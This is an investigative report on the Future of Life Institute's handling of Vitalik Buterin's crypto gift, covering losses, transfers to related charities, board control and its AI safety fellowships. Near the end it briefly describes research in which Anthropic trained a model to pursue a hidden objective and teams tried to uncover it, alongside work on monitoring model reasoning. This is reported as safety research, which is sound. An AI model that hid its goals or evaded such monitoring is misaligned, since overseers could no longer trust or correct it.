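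The published totals don't show which assets lost the money. FLI had at least some ordinary investments, because a related organisation, the Lightcone Foundation, received a large amount of them in the same year. Lightcone's first return, which the website Siviq reproduces, lists $162.6 million in contributions from related organisations, including $112.6 million in publicly traded securities, a category that includes listed shares and funds. That money probably began as Buterin's gift, in which case somebody had already moved a good part of it out of cryptocurrency. FLI had reported no publicly traded securities at the end of 2021, so it may have bought them in 2022 or previously listed them under another heading.

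A cautious portfolio would have lost less. FLI's losses equaled 28 percent of its opening net assets, and it held some of those assets for only part of the year. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 18 percent in 2022 including dividends, and ether lost about two thirds of its value.

A mixture of shares and cryptocurrency would fit the total loss fairly well. If the $123.9 million in "other assets" was cryptocurrency that fell as far as ether did, FLI lost about $83 million on it. If the $335.0 million in "other securities" fell as far as the S&P 500, FLI lost another $60 million, for a total of $143 million. But technology shares alone could also explain the loss, since the Nasdaq Composite fell by a third, and a third of both categories together is $153 million. If the "other assets" were USDC, which kept its value, then the "other securities" must have lost 45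 percent, which would be very bad for ordinary shares.

FLI told the public much less about 2022 than its accounts contain. In its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), FLI reported income of "about 10,000 USD" and spending of $4.4 million on its own activities, and wrote that the difference came out of its endowment. It listed a selection of its grants separately, but mentioned neither the $150.8 million in losses nor the $372.7 million total for grants. A reader would naturally conclude that the endowment had shrunk by a few million dollars. FLI had some reason to leave the transfers out of a summary of its own activities, especially if it thought of the related organisations as still holding its endowment. That doesn't explain why it left out the losses, which were 34 times as large as the spending it reported.

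### How much the gift was really worth

Buterin's estimate that FLI cashed out "something like $500M" is about 8 percent below the $542.3 million that the 2021 return suggests. He may simply have been rounding, but late sales could also explain the difference. If FLI kept some SHIB into 2022 and its entire $90.0 million loss on sales that year came from selling it, the tokens brought in $452.3 million in total. His estimate is about halfway between that total and the $542.3 million FLI would have received if it had sold all the tokens by the end of 2021.

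CoinDesk's headline called the gift a $1 billion "war chest" for AI policy, roughly double any of these figures. FLI and CryptoRelief together raised about $1 billion from their tokens, but FLI alone never had that much, even on paper.

By the end of 2022, the total had fallen further, to $384.3 million, or 58 percent of the value FLI had recorded for the tokens. This includes the $372.7 million that FLI granted to other organisations that year and the $11.6 million it kept. FLI had spent $16.1 million in 2021, mostly on grants, and $6.3 million on running costs in 2022. Losses on sales in 2021 and on investments in 2022 made up nearly all the rest of the difference.

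## 2022 to 2026: where the endowment is held and who controls it

During 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave away $372.7 million, nearly everything it had left from Buterin's tokens. About half went to two new charities that FLI's directors run, and the other half is much harder to trace. One of the two charities, the Lightcone Foundation, now pays almost all of FLI's bills.

### Where the $372.7 million went

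A charity names the American organisations it funds in Schedule I of its Form 990, and reports grants abroad in Schedule F. Kindora, a database for charities looking for funders, copies the Schedule I entries from several of FLI's returns but puts the wrong years on them. For example, it dates the grant that established Lightcone to 2025, although Lightcone reported receiving exactly that amount in 2022. The amounts are more reliable, and many match other documents to the dollar. The table combines these amounts with the total from FLI's accounts.

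| Recipient of FLI's grants in 2022 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 | 44% |
| Future of Life Foundation (FLF) | $25,025,000 | 7% |
| Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 | 1% |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 | under 1% |
| Unknown, found by subtraction | about $181 million | 49% |
| Total | $372,709,520 | |

Lightcone presumably received $50.0 million of its grant, the part that wasn't in listed securities, in cash. According to its return for 2022, which Siviq reproduces, it ended the year with $147.7 million, including $129.5 million in listed securities, $11.6 million in stakes in private companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds and $100 in cash.

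FLF is a separate charity, registered in Washington, DC, whose first tax year began on 25 February 2022. Its purpose is to develop and support institutions that steer technology away from large-scale risks. It planned to start "three to five new organizations per year", according to Politico's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024). It spent nothing in 2022 and kept FLI's grant in savings.

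About $181 million has no named recipient. The exact figure depends on which grants belong to 2022, but it would be at least $158 million even if FLI had made every grant on Kindora's list that year, except those on FLI's 2024 return.

FLI probably didn't spend the untraced money. In March 2024 its spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets. Lightcone fits the second description, but it received only 44 percent of the 2022 grants. Cumming's statement can be accurate only if a large part of the untraced money also went to a donor-advised fund or a nonprofit that mainly manages assets.

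If the recipient was an American donor-advised fund, it should appear in Schedule I. Kindora lists smaller payments from FLI to the sponsor of such a fund, so in that case it would have missed by far the largest one. A foreign recipient would explain the omission more easily, because Kindora leaves out foreign grants. It lists none of the $1.0 million in foreign grants that FLI made in 2024.

One possible foreign recipient is Future of Life Institute Europe, a related grantmaking body in Geneva that Lightcone lists on its return. This is only a guess, because Lightcone's return doesn't show whether the Geneva body received any of the money. FLI's full 2022 return should show whether the money left the United States. It may not name a foreign recipient, since the 2024 return, as Siviq reproduces it, breaks down foreign grants only by region.

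### An endowment that comes back as donations

Lightcone began sending money back to FLI in 2023. Kindora lists grants from Lightcone to FLI of $4,250,000 and $21,050,000. Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* list the same two sums as "non-cash contributions of investments" for 2023 and 2024. In other words, Lightcone gave FLI securities, which FLI sold when it needed cash. The 2025 figures come from a note to that year's accounts, which names Lightcone.

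| Year | Contributions from Lightcone | Contributions from everyone else | Lightcone's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 | 87% |
| 2024 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 | 99.6% |
| 2025 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 | 99.9% |

FLI leaves Lightcone's payments out when it describes its income to the public. Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) put FLI's total income at about $625,000 and said that the endowment had covered the rest of its spending. On its website, FLI put its 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000. These figures give a better idea of FLI's fundraising than its accounts, which make it look as if FLI attracted $21.1 million from donors in 2024. But FLI didn't name Lightcone in the annual report or on that page, so a reader who compared them with the accounts would have had trouble explaining the difference.

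Kindora lists a second grant from FLI to Lightcone, of $6,511,558. FLI almost certainly paid it in 2023, because Lightcone's contributions for 2022 equal the first grant exactly and FLI's 2024 return doesn't include the second. About two thirds of the $9.9 million that FLI reported spending on grantmaking in 2023 was therefore a transfer to the body that holds its endowment. Excluding this transfer, FLI spent $9.8 million that year, out of a reported total of $16.3 million.

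FLI itself holds very little money. Its net assets were $1.2 million at the end of 2023, enough to cover about four weeks of spending at the rate shown in its accounts, and $5.1 million at the end of 2024. Bordelon wrote in March 2024 that FLI's "war chest" put it on a par with the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, which could only be true if FLI's related organisations were counted too.

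Charities must state on Form 990 whether they hold an endowment, either directly or through a related organisation, and money set aside by the board counts. FLI answered no for 2024, even though it told the public that year that its endowment had covered the shortfall. Lightcone answered no for 2022, but it classed all its net assets as donor-restricted, while FLI classes all of its own as unrestricted. Lightcone's money came from FLI, so FLI presumably set the restrictions, and the directors who would enforce them at Lightcone also sit on FLI's board.

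### The donor-advised fund

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, in Mountain View, California, sponsors the donor-advised fund. Lightcone's only grant in 2022 was $10 million to this foundation. Lightcone explained on its return that it had set up a donor-advised fund there and "closely advises and monitors" how the money goes out. Kindora lists two later payments from Lightcone, of $2.25 million and $8.5 million, and one of $10 million from FLI that seems to date from 2021. If all four payments went into the fund, it received $30.75 million from them. FLI gave the foundation another $2.5 million in 2024, but for named projects.

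These sums are far too small to account for the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift, even when added to Lightcone's assets. Either the fund received much more in 2022 than Kindora shows, or Cumming was also counting another asset manager.

The fund seems to have paid for many of the grants that FLI announces as its own. FLI's 2023 annual report listed 16 grants worth $8.6 million under the label "Amount Recommended", the usual wording for grants from a donor-advised fund. FLI itself could have paid for only a fraction of these, because it reported $9.4 million in grants on its 2023 return, and all but $2.9 million of that went to Lightcone.

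Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) point out in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* that outsiders generally know little about what donor-advised funds ultimately support. FLI reduces this problem by voluntarily publishing lists of grants. But it doesn't state which entity paid for each grant, so outsiders can't use the lists to calculate how much is left in the fund.

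### How fast Lightcone is spending

Lightcone's latest available totals appear to be for 2024, since the Kindora page that gives them lists the $21.05 million in grants that FLI received that year but not the $45.2 million it received in 2025. Kindora doesn't label the totals, but if they follow the order it uses for FLI, they are assets of $174.4 million, revenue of $9.7 million and expenses of $34.1 million.

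The assets figure is also plausible. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, Lightcone gave away $46.0 million and received $6.5 million from FLI, yet its assets grew by $26.7 million. Without other contributions, that growth required investment returns of about $66 million, or 45 percent of its starting assets. The S&P 500 returned about 58 percent over those two years, so a portfolio mostly of shares could have earned that much.

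| Lightcone's grants, 2023 and 2024 together | Amount | Related organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | $25.30 million | Yes |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $10.75 million | No |
| Improve the News Foundation | $8.00 million | Yes |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | $1.89 million | Yes |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | $0.04 million | Yes |

More than three quarters of the money went to related organisations, and the rest to the sponsor of the donor-advised fund. The largest recipient after these two was Improve the News, which Lightcone's return describes as providing free access to unbiased news. Improve the News has received $16.3 million, including the earlier grants from FLI, which is about half of what FLI and Lightcone have paid into the Silicon Valley foundation.

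Lightcone's expenses in 2024 equaled 20 percent of its year-end assets, up from 7 percent in 2022. Some of this spending may only have moved money between accounts, because the donor-advised fund may still hold part of what it received. But in 2025 the payment to FLI alone equaled 26 percent of Lightcone's assets at the start of the year, and FLI's net assets fell to $4.3 million, so FLI must have spent about $46 million, slightly more than it received.

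The endowment can't last at that rate. If Lightcone earned 7 percent a year on $174.4 million and paid FLI $45.2 million at the end of each year, it would have $141 million left after the first payment, $106 million after the second, $68 million after the third and $28 million after the fourth. It couldn't make the fifth payment in full at the end of 2029, and its grants to other organisations would make it run short sooner.

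If another body still holds the untraced $181 million for FLI, the 2025 payment was about 13 percent of the combined total. That is still about three times the roughly 4 percent that would let a fund last indefinitely.

FLF's latest available tax return, which Siviq reproduces, is for 2022. FLF ended that year with assets of $25,035,877 and had spent nothing. It explained that it was newly formed and would use the money for research and operations starting in 2023.

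### The public support test

FLI is the oldest of these charities and the source of their money, but for tax purposes it exists to support FLF. FLI's 2024 tax return lists its mission as "to support the Future of Life Foundation" by steering technology towards benefiting life. Lightcone has the same legal purpose.

A charity funded mainly by gifts normally has to pass a *public support test* to avoid being treated as a private foundation. At least a third of its support over a five-year period must come from the public, and gifts from any one private donor count as public only up to 2 percent of total support. Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years, $9 million from one woman and $1 million from thousands of small donors. Only $200,000 of her gifts counts, so public support is $1.2 million, or 12 percent, and the charity fails the main test. It could still qualify under a looser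 test for charities with at least 10 percent public support, if it showed that it seeks money from the public and is accountable to the public in other ways.

Buterin's gift would have been a serious problem for FLI under this test. FLI's total support from 2017 to 2021 was about $681 million, so at most $13.6 million of his gift (2 percent of the total) could count as public support. All other donors gave about $12.5 million, which put public support at no more than $26.1 million, or just under 4 percent. FLI may still have been able to pass, because the rules let a charity exclude an unusually large and unexpected gift from the calculation.

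By 2024 at the latest, FLI no longer relied on the test. It reported that it was a *Type II supporting organisation* of FLF, which means the same people control both charities. Supporting organisations don't have to pass the test themselves. Lightcone reported the same status in 2022. FLI can't have qualified this way before 2022, because FLF didn't exist yet. The returns don't give a reason for the change, and the arithmetic above doesn't prove one.

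The evidence for 2022 is contradictory. Lightcone's return for that year lists FLI as a Type II supporting organisation, while FLF's return lists it as a charity with broad public support. The returns may describe FLI's status at different dates, or one of them may be wrong.

In practice, an organisation can support FLF without giving it money. FLI reported all $17.4 million of its 2024 expenses as support for FLF, including its grants to other organisations. It explained that FLF has the same mission, so grants that serve this mission count as support. Lightcone gave the same explanation for its $10 million payment to the donor-advised fund.

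FLF's first return doesn't show broad public support either. It counted $500,718 of its $25,035,877 as public support, which is exactly 2 percent. A single donor therefore provided all its contributions, and Kindora's grant record shows that the donor was FLI. FLF could still call itself a public charity because new charities have five years before they must pass the public support test.

FLF's five years end with 2026. For 2027, it will have to count its support from 2023 to 2027. FLI's first grant will no longer count, but FLF will need enough money from other donors in that period. The test also matters for FLI and Lightcone, because a supporting organisation has to serve a public charity. If FLF failed and became a private foundation, both would need another basis for their own status.

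A private foundation pays a 1.39 percent tax on its investment income and must normally spend about 5 percent of its investment assets each year. Neither rule would affect Lightcone much, since it already spends more than 5 percent. The lobbying rules would matter more, because a private foundation faces heavy taxes if it lobbies, while FLI, as a public charity, can spend up to $1 million a year on lobbying.

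### Who controls the money

In 2022 Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn filled every seat on the boards of both Lightcone and FLF. They also hold four of the five seats on FLI's board, and Viktoriya Krakovna holds the fifth. Unless Lightcone's board has changed a great deal since 2022, largely the same people decide how much it gives FLI and how FLI spends the money.

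Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married, which all three charities disclosed in some form. In 2022 she was treasurer of all three. He was president of FLI and Lightcone, and of FLF until Aguirre took over on 30 October. A treasurer is supposed to oversee the president's use of the charity's money, which is awkward when the two are married.

Lightcone and FLF had the same four directors in 2022, but Lightcone counted one of them as independent and FLF counted all four. Lightcone's count looks right. On Form 990, directors don't count as independent if the charity or a related organisation employs them, and in 2022 FLI paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. Lightcone included these payments on its return, but FLF reported that its directors had received nothing from related organisations. FLF also didn't report FLI's $25 million as a grant from a related organisation.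 These look like mistakes in a new charity's first return, but anyone who read only that return would get the wrong idea of who FLF's directors were and where its money came from.

FLI counted two of its five directors as independent in 2024, presumably Tallinn and Krakovna. A subcommittee of independent directors sets executive pay, based on salaries at similar nonprofits and the executive's previous earnings. Aguirre, the executive director, received $513,622 in 2024, including benefits. Tegmark received nothing from FLI that year but $457,840 from a related organisation, which ProPublica doesn't name. Neither had drawn a salary from FLI before Buterin's gift.

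A director's independence on Form 990 depends mostly on pay and business dealings with the charity, so an independent director can still have a strong interest in what the charity does. Tallinn, a director and donor, is the clearest case. Bordelon reported that he had also invested in Anthropic and DeepMind, two of the companies whose work FLI wants governments to regulate. FLI's ban on donations from such companies doesn't stop someone with a stake in one from sitting on its board. Krakovna has worked for DeepMind.

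It isn't clear how Tallinn's investments would influence him. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Bordelon that licensing rules like those FLI favours could protect leading AI companies from smaller competitors, which would benefit an investor in Anthropic. But in 2023 FLI also called for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, which would have hurt Anthropic. He has a conflict of interest either way, and a sensible policy would require disclosure and have him step aside from some decisions.

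FLI has a conflict-of-interest policy. For 2024 it reported that directors and officers had filed yearly disclosure statements, that the whole board had reviewed them, and that it had found no conflicts. The board's small size weakens this arrangement. Each director's statement goes to four colleagues, at least two of whom have received pay from FLI or a related organisation since 2022. The finding of no conflicts is also hard to reconcile with Tallinn's investments, unless the policy covers only transactions with FLI itself.

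ProPublica labels FLI's 2022 return "Reported conflict of interest transactions". On its page for another charity, the Pacific Neuroscience Institute Foundation, ProPublica explains that the label covers loans, grants and business dealings with insiders, their relatives or companies they control. FLI would have described the transactions in Schedule L. The label alone doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, since charities can lawfully do business with insiders if they report it.

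Buterin sits on none of the boards. FLI states on its website that he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions, and that Tallinn is the only donor who influences its positions. The tax returns are consistent with this, though they wouldn't show informal influence. The arrangement protected FLI from pressure by a donor who had supplied nearly all its money, but it also left him no way to object except in public.

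### Is this arrangement normal?

Cumming called it a "routine setup for nonprofits managing large resources", and in many ways it is. Universities and hospitals often keep their investments in a separate foundation, which can protect the money if someone sues the university or hospital. Type II supporting organisations are legally expected to have overlapping boards. Lightcone also looks cheap to run, since in 2022 it had no employees and its only reported expense was its $10 million grant.

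Grants between the charities are also easy to check when both returns are available. FLI described its grant to Lightcone as going to "a related organization", and Lightcone reported the same amount to the dollar. Independent auditors have examined FLI's accounts, and Lightcone reported an audit for 2022.

The case that the structure is opaque rests mostly on what FLI has told the public. In its annual report for 2022, FLI mentioned "a major organizational restructuring" in the introduction but named neither Lightcone nor FLF. The selected grants listed in the report totaled $3.7 million, about 1 percent of what FLI gave away that year. FLI disclosed Buterin's gift, valued at €603 million, in a European Union transparency filing in 2023, but Bordelon described the filing as "little-noticed" and the gift as previously unreported.

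Delays in disclosure made it even harder to find out where the money was. FLF's president signed its return for 2022 in November 2023, and FLI published its annual report for 2023 in June 2025. For most of that time, a journalist or donor who wanted to know where the money was held had to ask FLI. Bordelon did, and the answer he received didn't name the organisations that held it.

The structure is ordinary, and the filings contain no sign that anyone has taken money for private use beyond their reported salaries. But FLI has disclosed the structure poorly, especially for an organisation that says it is committed to transparency. Its audited accounts for 2025 are better, because they name Lightcone as the source of its income. FLI could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing a short table of what each related organisation and the donor-advised fund hold, and by naming whoever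 received the other $181 million.

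## The Buterin fellowships in AI existential safety, 2021 to 2026

About seven weeks after Buterin's gift, FLI announced that it would use some of the money for a $25 million, multi-year programme to reduce existential risks (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*). That was about 5 percent of what the tokens brought in. The programme funded projects through the Shiba Inu Grants and people through awards named after Buterin.

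The Future of Life Institute's first plans for the fellowships were broader than the programme that followed. It tentatively proposed high-school summer programmes and college internships as well as awards for graduates, and it wanted academic work in computer science, behavioural science and policy. Today it lists three fellowships: one for PhD students in technical AI safety, one for postdoctoral researchers in the same field, and one for PhD students who study US-China relations over AI.

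### What FLI offers, and for what research

A technical PhD fellow receives tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for travel, computing and other research costs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. FLI may extend the funding beyond five years. Postdocs get $80,000 a year and the same research fund, for up to three years. Outside the US, UK and Canada, FLI adjusts the stipend to local conditions.

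At first, only people about to start a PhD could apply, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (September 2021). By early October, FLI had also opened applications to current PhD students who had no other funding for AI existential safety research.

Applicants have to work on what FLI calls *AI existential safety*. This includes research that analyses the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which kinds of research could make one less likely. It also includes technical research that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to "extremely low levels". Examples include giving AI systems objectives that don't reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks.

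FLI narrows the definition by excluding work on keeping self-driving cars from crashing, stopping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, and making AI more capable in general. But it accepts any of these if the applicant has a coherent plan for applying the work to existential risk, so eligibility depends heavily on how generously reviewers read the plan.

### From application to award

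FLI usually takes PhD applications in the autumn and postdoc applications a few weeks later. Applicants describe the research they want to do, and current PhD students must also explain how the fellowship would let them continue or switch to safety research. FLI reimburses shortlisted candidates for the cost of applying to up to five PhD programmes.

Outside academics then choose the winners. In the first round, a panel of 25 picked nine people from almost 100 applications (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). Students who are chosen receive the award only if a university accepts them and all their advisers agree to support the research, though first-year students need only one willing professor. Postdocs need a mentor's written commitment. PhD fellows send FLI a progress report of about one page each year, and postdocs need a satisfactory report to have their funding renewed.

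The adviser's agreement is a weak check, because a professor who agrees gets a student someone else pays for. Requiring it may also count against unusual projects, since an applicant would struggle to get a signature for a promising idea that no professor recognises as computer science. A field this young probably has ideas like that.

FLI now attaches a condition about later jobs. Fellows must confirm that they know of FLI's view that moving from the fellowship to a company racing to build human-level or superhuman AI, without pushing for strong binding regulation, is "a net negative for humanity". This applies even to jobs on a safety team. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. Fellows who take a job at one within two years of finishing must give half their gross pay, including stock and bonuses, to a charity that they and FLI agree on. Someone earning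 $300,000 in salary and $200,000 in stock a year would give away $250,000 a year. The two-year limit applies to when the fellow takes the job. FLI sets no end date for the donations and mentions no penalty for breaking the promise.

FLI's stated purpose is a research community without financial conflicts of interest. On this point, it asks more of its students than of its board, whose members include Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, and Krakovna, who has worked for DeepMind. FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* contains the same pledge. Jones's detailed summary of the 2022 terms doesn't include it, so the pledge probably doesn't bind the first class.

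### The US-China fellowship

FLI's third fellowship began around September 2024, and its first students joined in 2025. It pays the same as the technical PhD award. The University of Vienna called it a Vitalik Buterin fellowship too in a notice, though FLI no longer uses his name for it.

In *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes a fellowship for research on how to lower the risks of competition between the two countries. FLI suggests studying how to stop a race in which each government cuts corners on safety for fear of the other. Students might look for lessons in nuclear history, where personal ties between scientists affected whether the US shared safety technology with its rivals. They might also ask whether arms control can work when an inspector can't tell a military AI system from a civilian one. Other suggested topics include whether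 treaties, technical standards or informal norms would suit the two governments best, and what other countries could do to help. FLI doesn't list the pledge about AI companies among the terms of this fellowship.

### How many fellows, and what they cost

FLI has named 26 fellows across the three programmes.

| Class | Technical PhD | Technical postdoc | US-China PhD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
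| 2022 | 8 | 1 | – | 9 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 5 | 26 |

The years are slightly uncertain because FLI revises its lists. An earlier version of its *Technical PhD Fellowships* listed Yawen Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge, while the current version lists Duan in the class of 2026 at Oxford.

Six of the 17 technical PhD fellows went to the University of California, Berkeley, three to Oxford and two to Stanford. Carnegie Mellon, MIT, ETH Zurich, Cambridge, the University of Washington and the Max Planck Institute in Germany had one each. Berkeley also hosted the first postdoc, Nisan Stiennon, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The five US-China fellows are at Oxford, Cambridge, King's College London, Johns Hopkins and the University of Southern Denmark, one at each.

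Under the fellowship terms, a PhD student receives $50,000 a year in stipend and research funds, plus tuition. Tuition varies widely, but if it is between $20,000 and $60,000 a year, each PhD fellow costs roughly $70,000 to $110,000 a year. A postdoc costs about $90,000 a year.

In the 2026–27 academic year, all 22 PhD fellows and the two postdocs from 2024 could still be in their first five years. Funding them all that year would cost $1.7 million to $2.6 million, or about 4 to 6 percent of what FLI spent in 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because some fellows have already finished or left. If everyone had stayed for the full term, all 26 awards would cost $9 million to $13 million. This is between a third and a half of the $25 million programme, but only 2 or 3 percent of what FLI raised from Buterin's tokens. The estimate excludes events and any university overhead. FLI runs the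 technical fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, a related organisation that also gets money from Lightcone, so some of the cost may appear in that charity's accounts.

FLI offers more per student than Open Philanthropy, which budgeted about $1.84 million over five years for the 11 PhD students in the 2022 class of its own AI fellowship, or about $167,000 each. FLI's stipend and research fund alone come to $250,000 per student over the same period.

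### Four members of the first class

Zhijing Jin had the most conventional academic career of the four, moving from the Max Planck Institute to an assistant professorship at the University of Toronto. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested whether AI agents can share a limited resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely if the others do the same, but any one agent does better in the short run by taking more. Most of the language models overfished until the stock collapsed. Even the best one kept the fish alive for the full 12 months in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers had them consider what would happen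 if everyone acted the same way.

Erik Jenner, at Berkeley, worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied whether a strong chess network looks ahead even when it chooses a move without searching through possible continuations. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy. Interfering with that activity made the network play worse, which suggests that it was using the information. In 2025 Jenner co-wrote a Google DeepMind paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models.

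Johannes Treutlein, also at Berkeley, studied what models can infer from scattered hints in their training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example identified it. A model may therefore infer a dangerous fact even if its developer deletes every explicit mention of it from the training data. Treutlein later joined Anthropic.

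Stephen Casper, whom FLI still lists at MIT, worked on the weaknesses of existing safety methods. The main one in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences, then train the first to score well on those predictions. Casper led a review of the method with more than 30 authors, including two other fellows from the class of 2022, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar. They found problems at each stage and argued that better engineering could solve only some of them. For example, people can't reliably judge answers to questions that are too hard for them.

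### What the programme changed

These papers are good evidence that the panel chose capable people, but much weaker evidence that the fellowship caused the research. Strong American computer science departments normally pay their PhD students through research grants or teaching, and several fellows were already committed to the field. Caspar Oesterheld, for example, had been publishing on cooperation between AI systems for years before joining the class of 2023.

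FLI requires existing students, but not new ones, to show that they have no other funding for safety research. For a new student at Berkeley, the fellowship probably removes the need to teach or to work on whatever an adviser's grants cover. The adviser can also spend the money saved on someone else, so the fellowship may, in effect, partly fund an extra student whom FLI did not choose, working on any subject.

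FLI's own list of results doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out some of the most relevant work and includes some that the fellowship can't have paid for. It has 15 papers, 11 of them from Jin's group, but nothing by Jenner or Treutlein and no results so far from the postdocs. One of Jin's papers appeared at a December 2022 conference whose deadline was in May, months before the first fellows' academic year began. Others deal with political bias, human rights and content moderation, which are worthwhile subjects but hard to fit into FLI's definition without a generous reading of the plan.

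A proper evaluation would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. The first round had about 90 unsuccessful applicants, and FLI could ask the best of them what they did next. If most went on to do similar research with other money, the fellowship changed little. FLI's fellowship pages contain no such comparison, only the statement that fellows have had a "deep and lasting impact".

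The programme may have helped beyond its effect on individual students. Few universities treated AI existential safety as a respectable subject in 2021, and a named award with an academic panel was a sign to professors that it was one. FLI's workshops also brought fellows together. Casper, Chen and Anwar were at universities in three different countries when they wrote their review, though it had so many authors that they could easily have met some other way.

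FLI doesn't publish a count of fellows who joined AI companies. At least three of the eight PhD students in the first class did. Jenner joined Google DeepMind, and Treutlein and Erik Jones joined Anthropic. By FLI's present standard, that is a poor result for a programme meant to build an independent research community.

Whether this is bad depends on what safety researchers achieve inside these companies. FLI's side of the argument is that they can make a reckless company look responsible, and that people who own stock in it have a reason not to criticise it. But researchers inside the companies have access to models that outsiders lack. At Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer can, failed.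 Outsiders can do some of this work on openly available models, but those are not the most capable ones.

### The class of 2026 and the pause

The latest calls for applications closed on 21 November 2025 for PhD students and 5 January 2026 for postdocs. FLI chose three technical PhD fellows (Joie Zhang at Washington, and Lisa Thiergart and Duan at Oxford) and two for the US-China programme (Kristy Loke at King's College London and Oskar Galeev at Johns Hopkins). FLI hasn't listed a new postdoc since 2024.

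FLI then paused applications for all three fellowships, skipping the autumn 2026 round while it reassesses their direction. It has given no date for reopening them. Its notice is undated and doesn't mention Buterin's criticism of March 2026, so there is no good reason to link the pause to that criticism. The pause covers only new applications, so PhD students in the class of 2026 can still expect funding until 2031 if they take the full five years.

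## Grants to organisations and research projects, 2021 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported $403 million in grants for 2021 to 2024. Not counting the fellowships, only about $20 million of this seems to have reached organisations outside its own group. Most of the rest went to the charities that hold FLI's endowment, or to recipients FLI has not named.

### How much went to outsiders

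FLI's totals include transfers to charities that its directors run, chiefly Lightcone, FLF and the Improve the News Foundation. They also include money FLI paid into the donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to give away later. To avoid double counting, the table leaves out the transfers to those charities and counts the fund's money only when it leaves the fund.

| Year | Grants FLI reported | Paid directly to outsiders | Probably paid from the donor-advised fund | Outside total |
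|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.5 million | $0.3 million | unknown | at least $0.3 million |
| 2022 | $372.7 million | $1.3 million | $2.6 million | at least $3.9 million |
| 2023 | $9.2 million | $0.6 million | $8.6 million | about $9 million |
| 2024 | $7.3 million | $7.3 million | unknown | at least $7.3 million |
| 2025 | $26.7 million | unknown | unknown | unknown |

For 2021, Intellispect lists three organisations that received grants from FLI: Improve the News, The Future Society and the sponsor of the fund. The Future Society, a think tank, received $120,000 for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act.

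In 2022 FLI paid $1.1 million directly to a biodiversity project and $161,865 to Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, for a machine learning fellowship. The Good Ventures grant was about as much as Open Philanthropy budgeted for one student in its own AI fellowship. FLI also announced four grants in its annual report, totalling $2.6 million, that don't appear among the American recipients on its tax return. The donor-advised fund probably paid for them.

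The 2023 figure is the most misleading. FLI reported audited grants of $9,199,231, but 94 percent went to Lightcone and Improve the News, leaving $587,673 for everyone else. The $8.6 million in grants that FLI announced that year is a much better guide to its outside giving, if none of it went to a related organisation. A few of those grants may also be included in the $587,673, so the total is approximate.

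FLI's audited grants fell by a fifth in 2024, to $7,262,618. But its direct grants to outsiders rose twelvefold, because FLI gave nothing to Lightcone or Improve the News. FLI sent $2.5 million of the 2024 money through the Silicon Valley foundation for projects FLI had named in advance. The table includes this sum under direct grants and counts it only once.

The years in Kindora are unreliable, but the grants can be dated using Grantable, a similar database. It counts five grants to American organisations in 2022, four in 2023 and twelve in 2024, and reports that their total value fell by 29.7 percent between 2023 and 2024. The twelve grants on FLI's 2024 return total $6,285,957. The four from 2023 are almost certainly Lightcone's second grant, $2.1 million for Improve the News and two small grants, because these total $8,938,822 and the 2024 total is 29.7 percent lower.

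Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2024 grantmaking, $8,447,913. The difference comes from $195,000 in awards and $990,295 listed on FLI's tax return as "grant service contracts". FLI funds some research through contracts. Its largest contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, a French company that received $1.45 million for research on securing the computers that run AI, according to Siviq. Only one organisation received a larger grant from FLI for its own use that year.

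### Is FLI a major funder?

The $207.1 million that Kindora lists as FLI's annual giving combines three years of grants, and 96 percent of it went to Lightcone, FLF and Improve the News. FLI's grants to American organisations in 2024 totalled about a thirtieth of Kindora's figure.

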